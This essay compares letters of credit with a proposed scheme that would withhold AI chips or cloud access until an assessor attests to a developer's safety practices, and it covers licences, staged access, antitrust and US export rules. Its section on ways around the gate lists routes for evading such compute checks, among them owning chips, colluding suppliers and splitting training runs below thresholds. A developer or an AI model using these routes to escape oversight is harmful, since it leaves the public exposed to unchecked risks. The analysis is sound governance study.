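# Letters of credit as a model for making AI compute sales depend on safety attestations

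## How a bank pays against documents instead of goods

A documentary credit, also called a letter of credit, is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents, provided they appear to be in order. The bank does not inspect the goods. Companies use credits mostly in foreign trade, where a seller often knows little about the buyer and would struggle to sue it. The present form is about a century old, though merchants used cruder versions in antiquity.

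The method may be useful in governing artificial intelligence. Training the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. A seller of those chips, or of rented access to them, could withhold delivery until an outside body had signed a statement about the buyer's safety practices, much as a bank withholds payment until it receives the required documents. How far the comparison holds depends on why banks and traders accept payment against documents, and on the risks they knowingly leave with the buyer.

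### A seller and a distant buyer

A seller that ships goods abroad before payment may never be paid, and a buyer that pays before shipment may receive worthless goods or nothing at all. The goods can spend weeks at sea, and a court in one country may do little to help a creditor in another.

*International Trade and Letters of Credit* (Crozet, Demir and Javorcik, 2022) describes four ways to arrange payment. On open account, the seller ships first and the buyer pays after the goods arrive, so the seller carries the risk. With cash in advance, the buyer pays first and carries the risk. In a documentary collection, banks hand the shipping papers to the buyer in exchange for payment, but no bank guarantees that the buyer will pay. With a documentary credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay, and the seller can rely on that promise while it makes and ships the goods.

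At that point the seller trusts the bank's reputation, not the buyer's, as Meral (2012) observes in *The Fraud Exception in Documentary Credits*. According to Crozet and colleagues, this protects the seller from a buyer who refuses the shipment, takes the goods without paying, deliberately pays late, or disputes the quality to get a lower price. The buyer is also protected, because the bank pays only after someone has produced documents showing that the goods are on their way.

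### One sale, step by step

Suppose an Italian manufacturer sells 20 fruit-packing machines to a Chilean exporter for $250,000 each, or $5 million in total, including freight and insurance. The companies, sums and dates in this example are invented, but the duties and time limits come from the International Chamber of Commerce's *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007), known as UCP 600. These rules bind the parties to any letter of credit whose text adopts them, as almost all do.

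1. The two companies sign a sale contract. They agree on the machines, the price, shipment by 31 May and payment by documentary credit. They also agree which documents the seller must produce.

2. The buyer applies to its own bank in Santiago for the credit, which makes it the applicant. It lists the documents and undertakes to repay whatever the bank pays out. The bank charges $50,000 and asks for a cash deposit of $1 million. Banks sometimes want a deposit or other collateral before they will issue a credit, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU.

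3. The Santiago bank issues the credit and is now the issuing bank. It sends the terms to a bank in Milan, which passes them to the seller, known as the beneficiary. From the moment of issue the Santiago bank cannot back out, and nobody can cancel or amend the credit without the seller's consent. For a further fee the Milan bank adds its own promise to pay, called a confirmation, in case the Santiago bank fails or political trouble in Chile blocks the transfer.

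4. The seller loads the machines at Genoa on Wednesday 20 May. The shipping company signs a bill of lading.

5. The seller presents its documents to the Milan bank on Monday 8 June. It had 21 calendar days from shipment to do so, which would have run out on 10 June, and it also had to meet the credit's own expiry date of 20 June.

6. A clerk in Milan examines the papers against the credit and against one another. The bank has five banking days after the day of presentation, so it must decide by Monday 15 June. If it finds a mismatch, it may refuse to pay.

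7. The clerk finds nothing wrong, and the Milan bank pays the seller $5 million on Friday 12 June. The ship is due in Chile on 24 June.

8. The Milan bank forwards the papers to Santiago. The issuing bank makes its own examination and reimburses the Milan bank. The buyer then pays its bank the remaining $4 million, receives the papers, and uses the bill of lading to collect the machines at the port.

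By the time the buyer can open a crate, the seller has had the money for twelve days.

This sequence rests on several contracts. Frías García, in *The Autonomy Principle of Letters of Credit*, counts three: the sale between buyer and seller, the buyer's agreement to repay its bank, and the bank's promise to the seller. Meral adds the arrangement between the two banks. Each contract is independent of the others. The issuing bank must pay the Milan bank even if the documents are lost in the post between them, provided the Milan bank found them in order and sent them as the credit required. The seller cannot rely on the buyer's agreement with the Santiago bank to improve its own position.

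### What the papers show

A buyer could ask for dozens of documents, but four kinds are common: invoices, transport documents, insurance documents and inspection certificates. The ICC rules set requirements for the first three but have no article on inspection certificates, so the buyer has to write those requirements itself.

| Document | Who issues it | What it shows | What the bank looks for |
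|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial invoice | The seller; it needs no signature | The goods, the buyer and the price | The buyer's name, the currency of the credit, and a description of the goods that corresponds to the credit |
| Bill of lading | The carrier, the ship's master or an agent | That the goods are on board a named ship, bound for a named port | A signature, the date of loading, the right ports, and no note of damage to goods or packaging |
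| Insurance policy or certificate | An insurer, an underwriter or an agent | Cover against loss on the journey | The right currency, a start no later than shipment and, if the credit names no amount, cover for at least 110% of the goods' value including freight and insurance |
| Inspection certificate | Usually an independent inspection company | The quality, quantity or condition of the goods on the day of inspection | Whatever the buyer wrote into the credit |

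In the Italian sale the insurance must therefore cover at least $5.5 million.

A complete set of papers can still contain very little first-hand information about the machines. The seller writes the invoice. The insurer covers the journey and does not need to test the machines. The carrier knows that it loaded containers, but it did not pack them, and banks accept a bill of lading with the clause "said by shipper to contain", which means the carrier is repeating the seller's description of the cargo. Even a "clean" bill of lading is only one without an express note that the goods or packaging are defective. Meral points out that containers have made this weakness worse, since a seller can ship rubbish in a sealed box and collect payment before anyone opens it.

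Only the inspection certificate comes from someone whose job was to examine the machines.

### The autonomy principle

The system depends on the autonomy principle, which American lawyers call the independence principle. Under article 4 of the ICC rules, a credit is "a separate transaction from the sale", and the bank is neither concerned with the sale contract nor bound by it, even if the credit refers to it. The bank cannot withhold payment because of the buyer's claims against the seller. Under the same article, issuing banks should discourage buyers from attaching the sale contract to the credit. Article 5 begins, "Banks deal with documents and not with goods, services or performance". Under article 34, a bank is therefore not liable for false or inaccurate documents, or for the quality or even the existence of the goods.

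Suppose that on 10 June the Chilean buyer calls its bank to say that, according to a former employee of the manufacturer, the machines contain the wrong motors. The buyer asks the bank to hold the money until someone can check. The bank has to refuse. It must pay if the documents comply, and clear fraud by the seller is the only widely accepted ground for stopping payment. A complaint about the motors, even a justified one, is a dispute under the sale contract that the buyer must pursue against the manufacturer. The same principle covers standby credits, under which the bank pays when it receives a document stating that someone has failed to perform.

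This looks harsh on the buyer, and the reasons for it are mostly practical. In five banking days, a bank can compare four documents with a list, but it can't find an engineer, send them to a ship and hear both sides. Nor could it keep the necessary experts on staff, since the same desk may handle packing machines and fertiliser on the same day. Trans-Lex's *Autonomy and strict compliance of letters of credit and bank guarantees*, a commentary from the University of Cologne, explains that the bank need not determine whether the event behind a document took place, so it has only a formal question to answer. This also protects the bank, because it knows when it must pay and that the buyer must then repay it, without having to take a side in a dispute between buyer and seller.

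A letter of credit gives the seller certainty of payment. According to Trans-Lex, its purpose is to give the beneficiary "the equivalent of cash in hand". It would be worth much less if the buyer could suspend it with a telephone call. Frías García notes that sellers also use credits in their favour to support other transactions, which they can do before shipping anything. The Italian manufacturer, for example, might show its credit to a lender and borrow the money for steel and motors.

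The principle also determines who holds the money during a dispute. On open account, an unhappy buyer keeps its $5 million and the seller has to sue. With a credit, the seller has already been paid and the buyer has to sue for a refund, quite possibly in an Italian court. Both parties keep their rights under the sale contract, but litigation across borders is slow and expensive, so holding the money gives the seller a large advantage.

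In the 1980s, Chinese courts ignored the separation between the credit and the sale, and the reputation of Chinese banks suffered abroad. *The fraud exception in letters of credit* (Ding and Zeller, 2017) describes the country's first court case on a credit, from 1986. A Chinese buyer complained that machines from a Japanese seller fell short of the quality in the contract, and the court froze a payment of ¥216 million. The seller and the paying bank protested. Other courts issued similar orders, and eventually Chinese banks complained too. In 1989 the Supreme People's Court advised judges not to freeze payment merely because of a dispute over the sale. The advice was not binding, and courts often disregarded it until the Supreme People's Court issued formal provisions in 2005.

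Some lawyers think the separation goes too far. Frías García argues that nobody can fully detach a credit from the sale, since without a sale there would be no credit, and that indifference to the sale has encouraged abuse and fraud. Jurists in several Latin American countries have had trouble with the idea of a duty to pay that is independent of its cause. But Frías García expects that if courts keep interfering, sellers will accept credits only from banks in places where courts do not. The Chinese episode supports that prediction. Canadian case law lets parties who dislike the rule make payment depend on proof that the buyer owes the money. Their bank must then look into the sale, and they lose most of the speed and certainty that a credit normally provides.

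### What the buyer gives up

A buyer on open account can unpack the machines, run them for a week and refuse to pay for the ones that jam. The Chilean exporter gave up that power when it agreed to a credit. It also paid a fee and tied up $1 million for several months. The buyer still bears the risk that a dishonest seller may collect on fraudulent papers. Crozet and colleagues concede this in a footnote, so their claim that a credit eliminates the risk to both parties is too strong for the buyer.

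The trade finance consultant Pavel Andrle thinks that if a fraudster has already collected the money, the buyer should bear the loss rather than banks that acted in good faith. The buyer chose the seller and had the chance to investigate it, and the banks only carried out the instructions they received.

In exchange, the buyer controls the list of required documents. This list is nearly all the protection the buyer has, and Trans-Lex states that it covers only the documents and wording the buyer specified. Under the rule of strict compliance, the bank may reject documents that do not match the credit, but it will never ask for a document the buyer forgot to list.

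If the Chilean exporter had asked only for an invoice, a bill of lading and an insurance certificate, the seller could have shipped containers of scrap metal and still presented all three, even with an honest carrier and insurer. Andrle recommends that a buyer who does not know the seller require a pre-shipment certificate of quality from an independent inspection company and specify clearly what it must contain. An inspector might charge $15,000 to run each machine for an hour at the factory and record the serial numbers. If two machines failed, the seller would have no satisfactory certificate to present, and the bank would have grounds to refuse payment without knowing anything about packing machines.

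Nothing in the ICC rules requires an inspection certificate. The buyer has to want the inspection, get the seller to agree to it, and pay for it, either as a fee or through the price of the goods. The buyer also has to ask for the certificate before the bank issues the credit, because adding a document later requires the seller's consent, which a seller with something to hide will not give. Even with a certificate, the clerk in Milan can check only that it is signed and contains the right words, not whether the inspector ever went to the factory.

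### How much trade uses credits

Most trade does not use letters of credit. In 2011 they backed about $2.3 trillion of trade, or 12.5% of world trade in goods. This is the best worldwide figure, and it comes from Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr's *Trade finance around the world*, which used records from SWIFT, the network that carries nearly all messages between banks. The figure is old, and the two economists no longer have access to the data.

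Credits are most common in large sales between parties with moderate reason to distrust each other. The average American export shipment at the time was worth $40,000, while the average under a credit was $670,000. More than a third of China's imports used credits, compared with less than 2% of American imports. Sellers save the fee and ship on open account where courts are reliable. When the risk is very high, banks charge so much for a credit that sellers demand cash in advance. A credit also requires a working relationship between the buyer's bank and the seller's bank, and such relationships don't exist everywhere. More than 70% of the country pairs that traded in 2010 and included a sub-Saharan African country exchanged no credits.

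The share has probably fallen since 2011, judging by the United States. Niepmann and Schmidt-Eisenlohr (2026), in *Trade Finance Activities of U.S. Banks*, estimate that letters of credit supported $15–25 billion of American exports per quarter in 2024, down from about $43 billion in 2013. They point to the cost of anti-money-laundering rules, banks' retreat from relationships with foreign banks, and the growth of trade within multinational groups, where a subsidiary has little reason to fear that its parent will default.

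There are signs that demand for letters of credit is recovering. The ICC (2025) thought that tariffs and shifting trade routes might bring a resurgence, although its forecast still showed bank revenue from documentary trade growing more slowly than revenue from other kinds of trade finance up to 2029. In *The return of the letter of credit*, a May 2026 article in the trade publication Global Trade Review, bankers at HSBC and Citi reported rising demand. Citi's head of trade, Adoniro Cestari, named semiconductors and AI infrastructure among the sectors where the certainty of a credit is "often a prerequisite to transact". This is weak evidence, because Cestari's bank sells credits and the article gives no volumes, but it suggests that some companies in the AI supply chain already know how to make a very large payment conditional on a document.

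### Frontier compute and safety attestations

Frontier compute means advanced AI chips, or rented access to them, in the quantities needed to train or run the most capable models. Several companies are usually involved in supplying it. A chip designer such as Nvidia pays a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to produce its processors. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro builds the chips into machines with memory, networking and cooling. A cloud operator such as Microsoft or CoreWeave installs thousands of these machines in data centers and rents out access to them. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains AI models, often rents this access and may never own the chips it uses. Some companies fill several roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops models. A "compute purchase" can therefore mean a sale of chips to a server maker,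 a sale of servers to a cloud operator, or a rental contract with a developer, and only the rental involves the company whose safety practices are in question.

A safety attestation is a signed statement by a third party, the assessor, about a developer's safety or security practices or its models' test results. It might state that the assessor visited the developer between two dates and found in place every protection against model theft listed in a named standard. Of the trade documents above, the inspection certificate is the most similar, because it also records what an outsider found and signed. But the incentives differ. An inspector at the Italian factory examines the seller's goods for a buyer who is about to pay $5 million and has a strong reason to want the truth. An assessor would examine the buyer on behalf of the public, which is not a party to the sale, while the seller wants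 the revenue and the buyer wants the chips.

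## Where a safety condition could be placed in a chip or cloud sale

In a letter of credit, a bank pays the seller once the seller presents the required documents. Under a safety condition on compute, the buyer would present the documents, and a supplier would then release chips or cloud access. The developer buying the compute would be in the position of the Italian manufacturer, which had to produce acceptable documents before it was paid.

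| Task | In a letter of credit | In a compute sale |
|---|---|---|
| Present the documents | The seller | The developer |
| Examine them, and hold something back until they are in order | The bank, which holds back money | The chip seller or cloud operator, which holds back compute |
| Investigate and sign a report | An inspector | An assessor |
| Choose the documents, and bear the loss if they are false | The buyer | Nobody, unless the scheme appoints someone |

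A release condition is a term that withholds compute until a specified document arrives. Payment can still go ahead as usual.

The reversal also means that a less neutral party examines the documents. The Santiago bank had no stake in the packing machines and earned its $50,000 whether or not they shipped. A cloud operator examining an attestation is also the seller, and it earns nothing until it accepts the document. The facts being certified can also change more easily. A machine that passed inspection at the factory will be much the same when it reaches Chile, but a developer can drop a security measure the week after its chips arrive.

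### Four places for the condition

The safety condition could go into the financing of the chips, the supply contract, a government licence, or a cloud operator's terms for opening access in stages. These options differ mainly in who can waive the condition.

| Placement | Who drafts the condition | Who examines the attestation | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing: a letter of credit | The buyer of the chips, with the seller's agreement | The banks | The buyer, if its bank agrees |
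| Financing: a loan | The lender, in negotiation with the borrower | The lender | The lender |
| Supply contract | The seller and the buyer | The seller | The seller |
| Government licence | The government | A regulator, or the seller on its behalf | The government |
| Staged cloud access | The cloud operator and the developer | The cloud operator | The cloud operator |

**Financing.** Suppose a cloud operator buys $500 million of servers under a letter of credit, and adds to the required documents a safety attestation about the developer that will rent them. The server maker would not ship until it had the attestation, because without it the bank could refuse to pay. So a credit that governs only payment would also delay delivery. However, under the ICC rules, a bank that finds a mismatch in the documents may ask the applicant to waive it. The applicant here is the cloud operator, which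 wants the servers and could excuse the missing attestation. A careful server maker might also reject such a credit, because the developer, who is the buyer's own customer, could block payment by failing to produce the attestation.

A safety condition would be firmer in a loan, because the borrower could not waive it. Lenders to large construction projects commonly pay out in instalments and ask for documents before each one, such as an engineer's certificate that the work has reached a certain stage. A lender to a data center could add a safety attestation to that list. The lender could still waive the attestation, however, and since it wants repayment, it would insist on it only if a safety failure threatened the loan, for instance because a regulator might shut down the tenant.

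Two companies could write a release condition into their next supply contract without any change in the law. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that cloud operators could add safety requirements to their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative. But the two companies could delete the clause as easily as they wrote it. They could bind themselves by requiring a named outside body to consent in writing to any waiver, but neither has much reason to ask for that.

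A clause in a chip sale would also have to pass through several companies to reach an AI developer. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a cloud operator that has yet to sign up a developer, so there may be no developer to assess at the time of the first sale. Each company would have to impose the condition on the next, and the chip designer would depend on all of them to do it.

**A government licence** could carry the condition, and the buyer and seller could not then waive it between themselves. The government would write the list of documents, and delivery without them would be an offence, as it already is for some chip exports. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), Bill Foster, a member of the US Congress, proposes a control that would last beyond the sale by requiring time-limited licences to operate high-end AI chips, with circuitry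 to prove where the chips are. Foster hopes that debate over the conditions for getting a licence would lead to a useful discussion of safety. If a licence required a safety attestation, the developer would have to provide a new one at each renewal.

The main obstacle is legal authority. According to Heim and colleagues, American emergency powers let the government restrict dealings with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act lets it demand information from companies, but it would need new powers to stop an American developer's training run. In January 2025, President Trump's administration revoked the 2023 executive order that had introduced reporting rules for large training runs.

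**Staged cloud access.** A chip seller can withhold delivery only once, but a cloud operator keeps control of the machines throughout, so it can open part of the capacity at first and more as each new attestation arrives. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", since operators already do it. They also list milder steps, such as slowing a customer's access or limiting certain kinds of work pending approval. Staged access suits a certificate about practices that can change. The operator may still waive the condition, because it loses rent each time it refuses to open the next stage.

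A licence and staged access would work well together. The government would decide which attestation a developer needs, and the cloud operator would open each stage only when the required attestation arrived, with no more discretion than the bank clerk in Milan.

### Who loses if the attestation is false

The Chilean exporter stood to lose $5 million if it chose its documents badly, so its bank could follow the exporter's list mechanically.

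Neither party to a compute sale gains anything by waiting for a safety attestation. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at a hypothetical price of $2.50 an hour each, or $6 million a day. If the attestation arrives three weeks late, the cloud operator loses $126 million in rent, and the developer may fall three weeks behind its rivals. If they go ahead on a false attestation and criminals later steal the model and use it to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients, who had no part in the contract.

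Both companies would therefore prefer an attestation that is quick, cheap and vague. Even without collusion, the developer would look for an obliging assessor, the cloud operator would have no reason to object, and the paperwork would be in order.

Recent events suggest that the pressure on developers is strong. The US law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its voluntary safety policy and would no longer commit to delaying, on its own, certain potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. People who say they face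 such pressure are unlikely to insist on a stricter assessor than the contract requires.

The gap between private and public interest varies with the kind of safety measure. A developer doesn't want a rival or a foreign government to steal its models, and Heim and colleagues note that cloud operators have strong business reasons to protect their clients' data. Both might welcome an honest report on locks, passwords and network security, at least until the improvements cost more than they expect to lose from a theft. They have much less to gain from a finding that the developer's next model could help someone make a biological weapon. A scheme that began with security would therefore conflict less with the companies' incentives.

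Someone outside the sale would have to take the applicant's role, writing the list of required documents and refusing to waive it when both companies want to proceed. A lender or insurer has money at stake, but only for losses the developer would have to pay, which may be a small share of the harm. A public authority is the natural candidate. Its motive is weaker than the Chilean exporter's, because it would not lose $5 million if an attestation proved false, but it does not profit from delivery and is accountable, however imperfectly, to the people at risk.

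In a purely private scheme, the nearest substitute is an independent body with a contractual veto over waivers. The companies should not be able to replace it or cut its funding for refusing a waiver.

### Compute providers as gatekeepers

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that applies letter-of-credit rules to compute. The model combines two literatures that have developed separately, one on the law and practice of trade finance and one on regulating AI through the hardware it needs. The literature on AI hardware already contains most of the case for putting a release condition at the point of supply.

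An early proposal came from Egan and Heim in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They pointed out that American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips but not remote access to the same chips through the cloud, and wanted cloud operators to verify who their largest customers were, as banks must. Heim and colleagues took the idea further a year later. They gave compute providers (their term for companies that supply large-scale computing power, including for their own use) four jobs:

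- protecting models and data from theft;
- keeping records of who uses how much compute;
- checking that customers' activities match what they report;
- restricting access for those that break the rules.

Their argument is largely practical. A developer of the most capable models needs tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and only a few companies can supply them. Each provider serves several developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few firms. The rules would apply only above a very high level of use, so small customers would notice no change. Providers already collect much of the necessary information for billing, and they can cut off a customer's access. Governments already use private companies in similar ways. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks must look for money laundering.

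Heim and colleagues come closest to a documentary condition in discussing enforcement. A regulation could forbid providers to supply compute for training a model above a certain size until the developer proves that it has taken the required steps, such as notifying the government or obtaining an approval. Like the bank, the provider would need to see only the proof, and it too would have limited means of checking the facts itself. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could probably tell from the outside whether a customer was training a large model and roughly how much compute it was using. But it could not tell whether the developer had run a particular safety test without looking at the customer's code or data, which customers would not accept. The provider could instead rely on an assessor's signed statement that the test had been run.

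Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, places the condition on the chips. Governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it took part in a regulatory scheme. The scheme would grow in stages, from a risk assessment before each large training run to audits of data centers and independent tests before release. Outside auditors could carry out some of the assessments. Belfield thinks the threat to withhold chips would be effective because new generations arrive so quickly that even a company with a stockpile would soon fall behind if its supply were cut off.

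Belfield proposes eventually extending the condition to whole countries. Under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, member states would not export large quantities of advanced chips to a country unless an international agency had found its AI regulation adequate. A government would have to meet the condition, and the agency judging it would have no interest in the sale. This comes closer than any private contract to supplying the missing applicant. But Belfield expects the agreement to take years or decades, and acknowledges that countries whose regulation was found inadequate would resent it.

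Another proposal, in Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, is for anyone with a large number of chips to register a training run in advance. The developer would state which safety measures were in place, how its previous model had performed in tests, and which tests it planned for the next one. The data center might also register the run as an additional check. This would produce a useful document before the compute is used, but much of it would come from the developer, so in trade terms it is closer to the seller's invoice than to an inspection certificate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that existing regulation in the European Union, the United States and Britain has also relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

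### Ways around the gate

**Own chips and data centers.** Google is its own cloud operator, so it would be examining its own attestation. Others are moving in the same direction. Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter June 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom had announced a custom chip for running AI models. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover internal use, so that a company could not avoid them by saying it isn't a customer. But they concede that a firm has little reason to police itself, and suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspection by regulators.

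Most AI companies that design their own chips still need an outside manufacturer, usually TSMC, and Belfield observes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. A government could therefore attach the safety condition to the manufacturer's sale. The manufacturer would know even less than a cloud operator about the developer's safety practices, but it would only need to check documents, as a bank does under a letter of credit without knowing about the goods. The arrangement would work if an outside authority chose the documents, but would be close to worthless if TSMC and its customer chose them.

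**Suppliers that invest in their customers.** Heim and colleagues single out the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and the developer both gain from rapid progress. Chip sellers have also begun to finance their own market. According to Cravath's June newsletter, Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and others had launched a company to build AI infrastructure, starting with $10 billion in commitments. When a supplier refuses delivery to a customer it owns shares in, it loses money on both the sale and the shares. Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny, rules to keep providers independent of their customers and, in the longer term, limits on the partnerships.

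This is a serious objection to any scheme that lets the supplier waive the condition. It matters much less if the supplier may only check a document against a list and faces a penalty for delivering without the document.

**Other suppliers.** A developer that one cloud operator turns away can go to another, possibly abroad. It can also split its work among suppliers so that none sees enough to apply the condition, much as money launderers break up bank deposits. Heim and colleagues think splitting would be difficult for frontier developers, because each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times the training compute of the last. If the government sets its threshold just above current models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each share of the next training run below it, and few providers are that large. This argument depends on the government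 keeping the threshold up to date, and it is weaker for a company content to train a model only slightly larger than today's.

It is harder to prevent customers from moving abroad. Heim and colleagues worry that strict rules in one country would drive the riskiest customers to countries with none, and look to international agreements for a remedy. Belfield's proposal would cut off chips to countries that set themselves up as havens. This would work only while the United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and it gives everyone else a reason to smuggle chips or build their own.

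Belfield admits that the approach would be much less effective if better algorithms made frontier models cheap to train, or if developers learned to train them on scattered machines. A newer version of this objection concerns improvements made after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that developers increasingly get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, giving it tools and memory, or compressing its abilities into a small model that runs on a personal computer. In one illustration, a capability that would otherwise need a training run of 10²⁶ operations might need only 10²⁴ if the developer used more compute when running the model, so a rule triggered by the size of the training run would miss it.

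A condition on the quantity of compute rented would cover part of this. A company that runs a million copies of a model, or runs each copy for hours on a single task, still needs many chips, and the cloud operator can count them without knowing what they are used for. This is a good reason to attach a release condition to capacity instead of to a declared training run. The condition would not affect a model that anyone can download and run at home, because there is no sale to interrupt. A release condition could therefore cover the largest developers and deployments, but not serve as a general system of AI regulation.

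### When sellers agree on a condition together

A cloud operator that demands an attestation will lose business to any rival that doesn't. The main operators could prevent this by adopting the condition together, but doing so could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long been suspicious of joint refusals to supply, which lawyers call group boycotts.

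Developers already face a lawsuit over an alleged agreement on safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses, which they say came from paying for services that would improve more slowly.

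No ruling on these allegations has been reported yet, and they concern developers, not suppliers of compute. Still, the same theory would easily apply to suppliers. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all agreed to refuse developers without a certificate, a rejected developer could complain that three rivals had closed the market to it, and that one of them competes with it directly. A small developer could add that the cost of an attestation is a greater burden on it than on a large one. Heim and colleagues note that providers would also need to share information about customers to detect those who split their work across providers, which carries antitrust risk too.

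A safety motive may be a weak defence in an antitrust case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One contributor cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, and the Court rejected that defence. The contributor reads the decision as arguably barring courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another warns that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Most contributors opposed a special exemption for AI, although many thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help.

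An exemption also looks politically unlikely. Senators tried to attach one to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

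Suppliers have safer ways to proceed. Huamani notes that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to a company that decides on its own to slow down, and a cloud operator that sets its own terms is in a similar position. An independent standards body could write the attestation, and each operator could decide separately whether to require it. One of the Chamber's contributors thought that a standard-setting organisation might work within existing law. Operators could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

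A supplier that acts alone can also be sued. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025) describes a suit by ChatGPT subscribers who claimed that Microsoft had used an exclusive cloud contract to restrict OpenAI's supply of compute and push up prices. The judge later dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But Microsoft had to defend its contract in court, and a supplier that withheld compute from a customer it also competes with should expect the same.

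A government licence largely avoids the problem, because a company that obeys a legal requirement has not made an agreement with its competitors. The *Buist* complaint stresses that no agency had compelled the developers' conduct. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, and that President Trump had rejected the calls for it. For now, an American cloud operator that wants a release condition would probably have to adopt it alone and accept losing some customers.

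## What chip exporters and data centers must already document

US export law already requires paperwork about the customer before some chips can be delivered. The paperwork covers where the chips will go, who owns the company receiving them, and what that company will do with them. This requirement is the closest thing in force to a release condition, although the paperwork is not a safety attestation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules and changed them substantially in January and November 2026.

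### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The remote access gap that Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 dated from 2009, when the bureau advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which lets the Commerce Department skip much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect on publication, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

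Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to export or pass on advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will give a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centers anywhere in the world. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, such as a Dublin subsidiary of a Shanghai firm. The bureau already used this ownership test for direct sales, and confirmed in June that it applies wherever the chips go, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Officials will decide applications case by case. Computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, needs no licence under this provision.

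"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length adjusts for the fact that chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is roughly 760 H200s.

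That is little compute by frontier standards, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. The AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide export controls from January 2025, exempted up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer as a low amount, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The new threshold is less than half of that.

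Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, says an operator must add up the access it gives across linked data centers, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. This makes it harder for one operator to stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. A customer that rents 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators might still avoid triggering the threshold, because no single operator would exceed it.

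The rule also covers changes after delivery. If a data center buys chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export. A safety condition would need a similar provision for developers that drop a security measure after delivery.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable.

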